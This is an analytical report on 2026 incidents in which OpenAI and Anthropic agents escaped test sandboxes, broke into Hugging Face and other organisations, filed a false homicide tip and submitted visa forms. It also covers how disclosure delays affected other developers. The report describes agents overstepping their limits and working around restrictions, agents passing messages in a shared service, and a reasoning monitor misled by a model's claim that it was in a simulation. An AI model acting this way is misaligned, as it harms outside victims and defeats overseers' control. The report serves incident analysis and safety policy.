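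It is fairer to date each failure by when it happened and divide by the number of test runs. The three July incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. Suppose Anthropic fixed its tests and then searched the same number of similar runs. If nothing had improved, it should expect about three more incidents, with about a 5% chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the fixes worked, and getting that evidence would not take decades. But it would mean little if the search missed some relevant runs, as the July search did.

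### The incidents and their dates

The table covers the main incidents disclosed between July and October. Most of the dates come from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the rest from the affected authorities or from news reports. The table leaves out the break-ins that Meta and Google reported, because those have no comparable timeline.

| Incident | When it happened | Developer noticed | Victim told | Made public | Who noticed first |
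|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July | Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, three break-ins during Irregular's tests | April onwards | 24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, a fourth break-in during the same contractor's tests | January | August | By September | September | Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent breaks into an Australian Medicare portal | Not dated | Not dated | Not dated | September | Not reported |
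| Anthropic, 20 visa forms | Disputed | Late September | 8–9 October | 9 October | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | Anthropic |

Hugging Face did not know whose agent was responsible when it disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible only on 20 July, after an alert on its systems, according to its technical report.

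Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in cybersecurity tests that one contractor, Irregular, had built. In each test, a Claude model was asked to break into a fictional target and told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that it did. The models attacked real organisations. In the worst of the July cases, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

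The Medicare case is the hardest to assess. OpenAI apologised in September for an agent's hack of an Australian health data portal, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026) relays BBC reporting that the agent accessed private data. Both articles mention the case only in passing and do not date the break-in.

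Sources disagree on the dates of the 20 visa forms. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) cites a State Department official who dated 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* puts one in May 2026 and the other 19 that August, and Hoefer gives the same months. Anthropic discovered these cases in late September 2026, so the oldest form had gone unnoticed for about 13 months or about four, depending on the account. The official is the more direct source, though PJ Media is a partisan outlet.

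Of these incidents, the false tip has the most firmly established dates. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the tip while making up sample tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A spam filter stopped the tip before it reached detectives. Anthropic took 72 days to notice what had happened and another nine to tell the police.

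Where the dates are complete, the developers took much longer to notice incidents than to disclose them. Anthropic published the false tip 11 days after discovering it. It published its first three break-ins six days after finding them, but the earliest had happened at least 12 weeks before. OpenAI got its first relevant alert eight days after the Hugging Face break-in began and told the public two days later.

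Most victims did not notice the incidents themselves. The Philadelphia police did not know about the tip, and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached about the Irregular break-ins had not known about them. Outside testers found a few cases. The UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests. Transluce, a research group, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumed to be OpenAI's, according to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*. Developers find most of these failures by searching their own records, so a developer that does not search will probably have nothing to share.

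### Whether earlier notice could have helped

OpenAI had warning signs long before July. On 20 April its agents left a file in a shared software service, the first known case of its kind. By late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the service to exchange messages and reaching the internet when it was not supposed to. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

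A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out the service. Staff closed the gaps they had found, and the next day they told the software's maker about a flaw. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet, and three days later they broke into Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of them should have led to an earlier response. The leaders who handled the July alert did not realise that agents were exchanging messages, though another team had seen them do it in May. Since the lesson did not spread even within OpenAI, where neither competition law nor trade secrets prevented sharing, rival companies had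 little chance of hearing it sooner.

Suppose OpenAI had recognised the problem and warned other developers within two weeks of 26 May, when its agents first got unplanned internet access. The warning would have come by 9 June, too late to prevent Anthropic's break-ins of January and April. It could have prevented any Irregular incidents that happened after early June, and probably the Hugging Face breach, since OpenAI would have had to take its own warning seriously.

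Noticing Anthropic's January break-in promptly would have helped more. If Anthropic had spotted it within two weeks, and Irregular had then checked the connections on its other tests, the three later break-ins would probably not have happened. This would not have required telling any competitor, because Anthropic and Irregular were already partners and the fix was to disconnect the machines.

Like any shared contractor, Irregular could also pass a weakness or a fix to other developers. The blog account *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says OpenAI described other incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach. Incidents with separate causes can still share a weakness, such as too little checking that a test is sealed off. Irregular did its own investigation, and the findings could help all its clients.

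Earlier warnings about leaky test environments would have done less to prevent the false tip, because that test used live web pages on purpose. The test needed an instruction not to submit forms. In August, more than a month after the model sent the tip, Anthropic asked its outside testers to state explicitly which actions a test allows.

### What reached other developers after July

Anthropic says that OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted it to search its own records. It began on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. It then urged other laboratories to do similar reviews. Most of the milder cases it published in October came from the same review after its scope widened, so OpenAI's announcement probably also helped bring the visa forms or the false tip to light. This is the clearest evidence that one AI developer's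 disclosure changed what a rival did.

At least one fix also spread from one developer to another. Anthropic's models had used a connection left open by mistake, so its own incidents gave it little reason to worry about models breaking out of a properly sealed environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that OpenAI's disclosure showed it should strengthen the environment itself. Anthropic also built simulations from the details OpenAI published and ran its own models in them.

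The disclosures by Meta and Google also followed OpenAI's, but the timing does not prove that OpenAI prompted them. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, at least four of about fifteen developers of powerful models had reported a break-in. The rest may have had no break-ins, not looked for them, or chosen not to publish what they found.

There is no public evidence that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include all four, passed on any of these lessons. OpenAI's August summary and Anthropic's July and August posts describe work with the victims, contractors and outside reviewers but do not mention the Forum. Members may have exchanged details privately. But Anthropic dates its search from a public announcement, so if the Forum passed on an earlier warning from OpenAI, it did not prompt that search.

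METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, may be better placed to pass lessons between companies. It reviewed the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, another research group, and then signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and lets employees share confidential information with METR. Investigators who have seen failures at two companies can notice what those failures have in common, although confidentiality may limit what they can tell either company about the other.

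### Remedies that both companies adopted

OpenAI and Anthropic made many of the same changes. Some of this overlap was probably common sense, since any company whose agents had reached the internet without permission would look at its isolation and monitoring first.

| Problem | What OpenAI did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reached outside systems | Tightened isolation and internet access | Strengthened isolation; later cut live internet access in all internal evaluations |
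| Nobody noticed in time | Alerts page staff, who must pause a severe case they cannot rule out in 30 minutes | Software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Agents did not give up on impossible tasks | Expanded training that rewards stopping or asking | Asked outside testers to confirm that each task can be solved |
| Existing work was too risky to continue | Paused some training of models meant for release | Paused cyber evaluations and higher-risk training |
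| Outsiders could not check the account | Brought in METR and Redwood | Signed an agreement with METR |

The lesson about impossible tasks is the best argument for pooling, because it appeared at both companies in different circumstances. The test that led to the breach had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before the breach. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. According to Anderson, in *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, Anthropic said most of its October cases involved what it calls persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction instead of stopping. Either company could have dismissed its own cases as a quirk of one test, but that is harder after seeing the other's.

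Anthropic has also found a weakness in monitoring models' written reasoning, which OpenAI's plan relies on heavily. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. When Anthropic tried its own monitors of this type on its July incidents, they missed the most worrying one. Mythos 5's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour. A developer that relies mainly on written reasoning could use this result to test its monitors before they fail in the same way.

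The first version of a lesson can be wrong, however. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which it thought had believed they were in a simulation. It later judged this claim too strong, because the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. It had also been somewhat encouraged in July when a newer model stopped once it recognised a real target. When researchers reran that model from points in the same record, it kept attacking in most cases. A rival that acted only on the July account would rightly have checked its network connections, but might have worried too little about its models.

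The remedies do not seem to have removed the behaviour. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these results apply to real systems because the models said they thought the test was a simulation.

### What the delays would cost

The observed delays can go into the earlier formula for repeats, (N − 1) × (1 − e^(−rD)), again assuming that each developer runs into a given flaw about once every two years (r = 0.5). D is the time from the first known event to the first public warning about that kind of failure, counted from the middle of the month where only the month is known. The results are low estimates because other developers still need time to install a fix after the warning.

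| Delay measured | Days | Repeats with 5 developers | Repeats with 15 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A two-week delay, for comparison | 14 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| OpenAI's first unplanned internet access to its July announcement | 56 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| False tip to publication | 83 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| First visa form to publication, if May 2026 | about 147 | 0.7 | 2.6 |
| January break-in to Anthropic's July announcement | about 196 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
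| First visa form to publication, if August 2025 | about 420 | 1.8 | 6.1 |

With fifteen developers, the observed delays allow about four to 23 times as many repeats as a two-week delay would. Noticing sooner helps more than publishing faster, as with the reporting deadlines compared earlier. In the false tip case, publishing on the day of discovery would have cut the delay from 83 days to 72 and the expected repeats from 1.5 to 1.3. Noticing the tip on the day the model sent it, and still taking 11 days to publish, would have cut the expected repeats to about 0.2.

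The assumed rate of one encounter every two years may also be too low. After January, Anthropic had three more break-ins in about six months, a rate of about six a year. If every developer ran into a flaw that often, there would be 2.9 repeats among fifteen developers with a two-week delay and 8.4 with a 56-day delay. But three events at one company, all involving one contractor, are too few to estimate a rate for the industry.

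These figures also assume that every developer acts on the warning. Suppose only four of the fifteen do, including the one that failed first, and the other eleven learn only from their own failures. With the 56-day delay, there would then be about 11.2 repeats instead of 1.0, and cutting the delay to two weeks would prevent only about 0.2 of them. If that is closer to how the industry behaves, getting more developers to search their records would help more than getting the first one to publish sooner.

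The incidents of 2026 do not yet show the real number of repeats. The Hugging Face breach, the false tip and the four Irregular break-ins all happened before OpenAI's announcement of 21 July, so neither it nor the remedies that followed could have prevented them. The 19 visa forms came later, if the August 2026 date is right, but they were a different kind of failure from the one OpenAI had announced. A failure of the same kind as Hugging Face counts as a repeat after disclosure only if it happened, and was not just published, after 21 July.

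### Whether the warning came in time

One reading of the 2026 incidents is that public disclosure did the job of a sharing system. Within three days of OpenAI's announcement, a direct competitor found break-ins it had not known about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's first public statement (OpenAI, 2026) that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. Disclosure also reached developers outside the Forum, without requiring an agreement between them.

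The other reading is that the warning came too late. Agents had been reaching the internet since May, and the first account had too little detail for others to learn much from it. Forlini's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 24 July Helen Toner, who runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called on OpenAI to share far more. OpenAI did not publish the full technical report until 26 August. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to review only 7 to 13 July, which left out the earlier warning signs.

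The dates support the second reading for everything up to 21 July and the first reading for what Anthropic did afterwards. Anthropic searched quickly once warned, so a similar warning in June might have prompted a similar search then, which makes the earlier silence look more harmful. It is less clear that developers will volunteer such warnings. OpenAI made its announcement after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to the police. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the first victims it contacted had not noticed, but only after a rival had made its own announcement.
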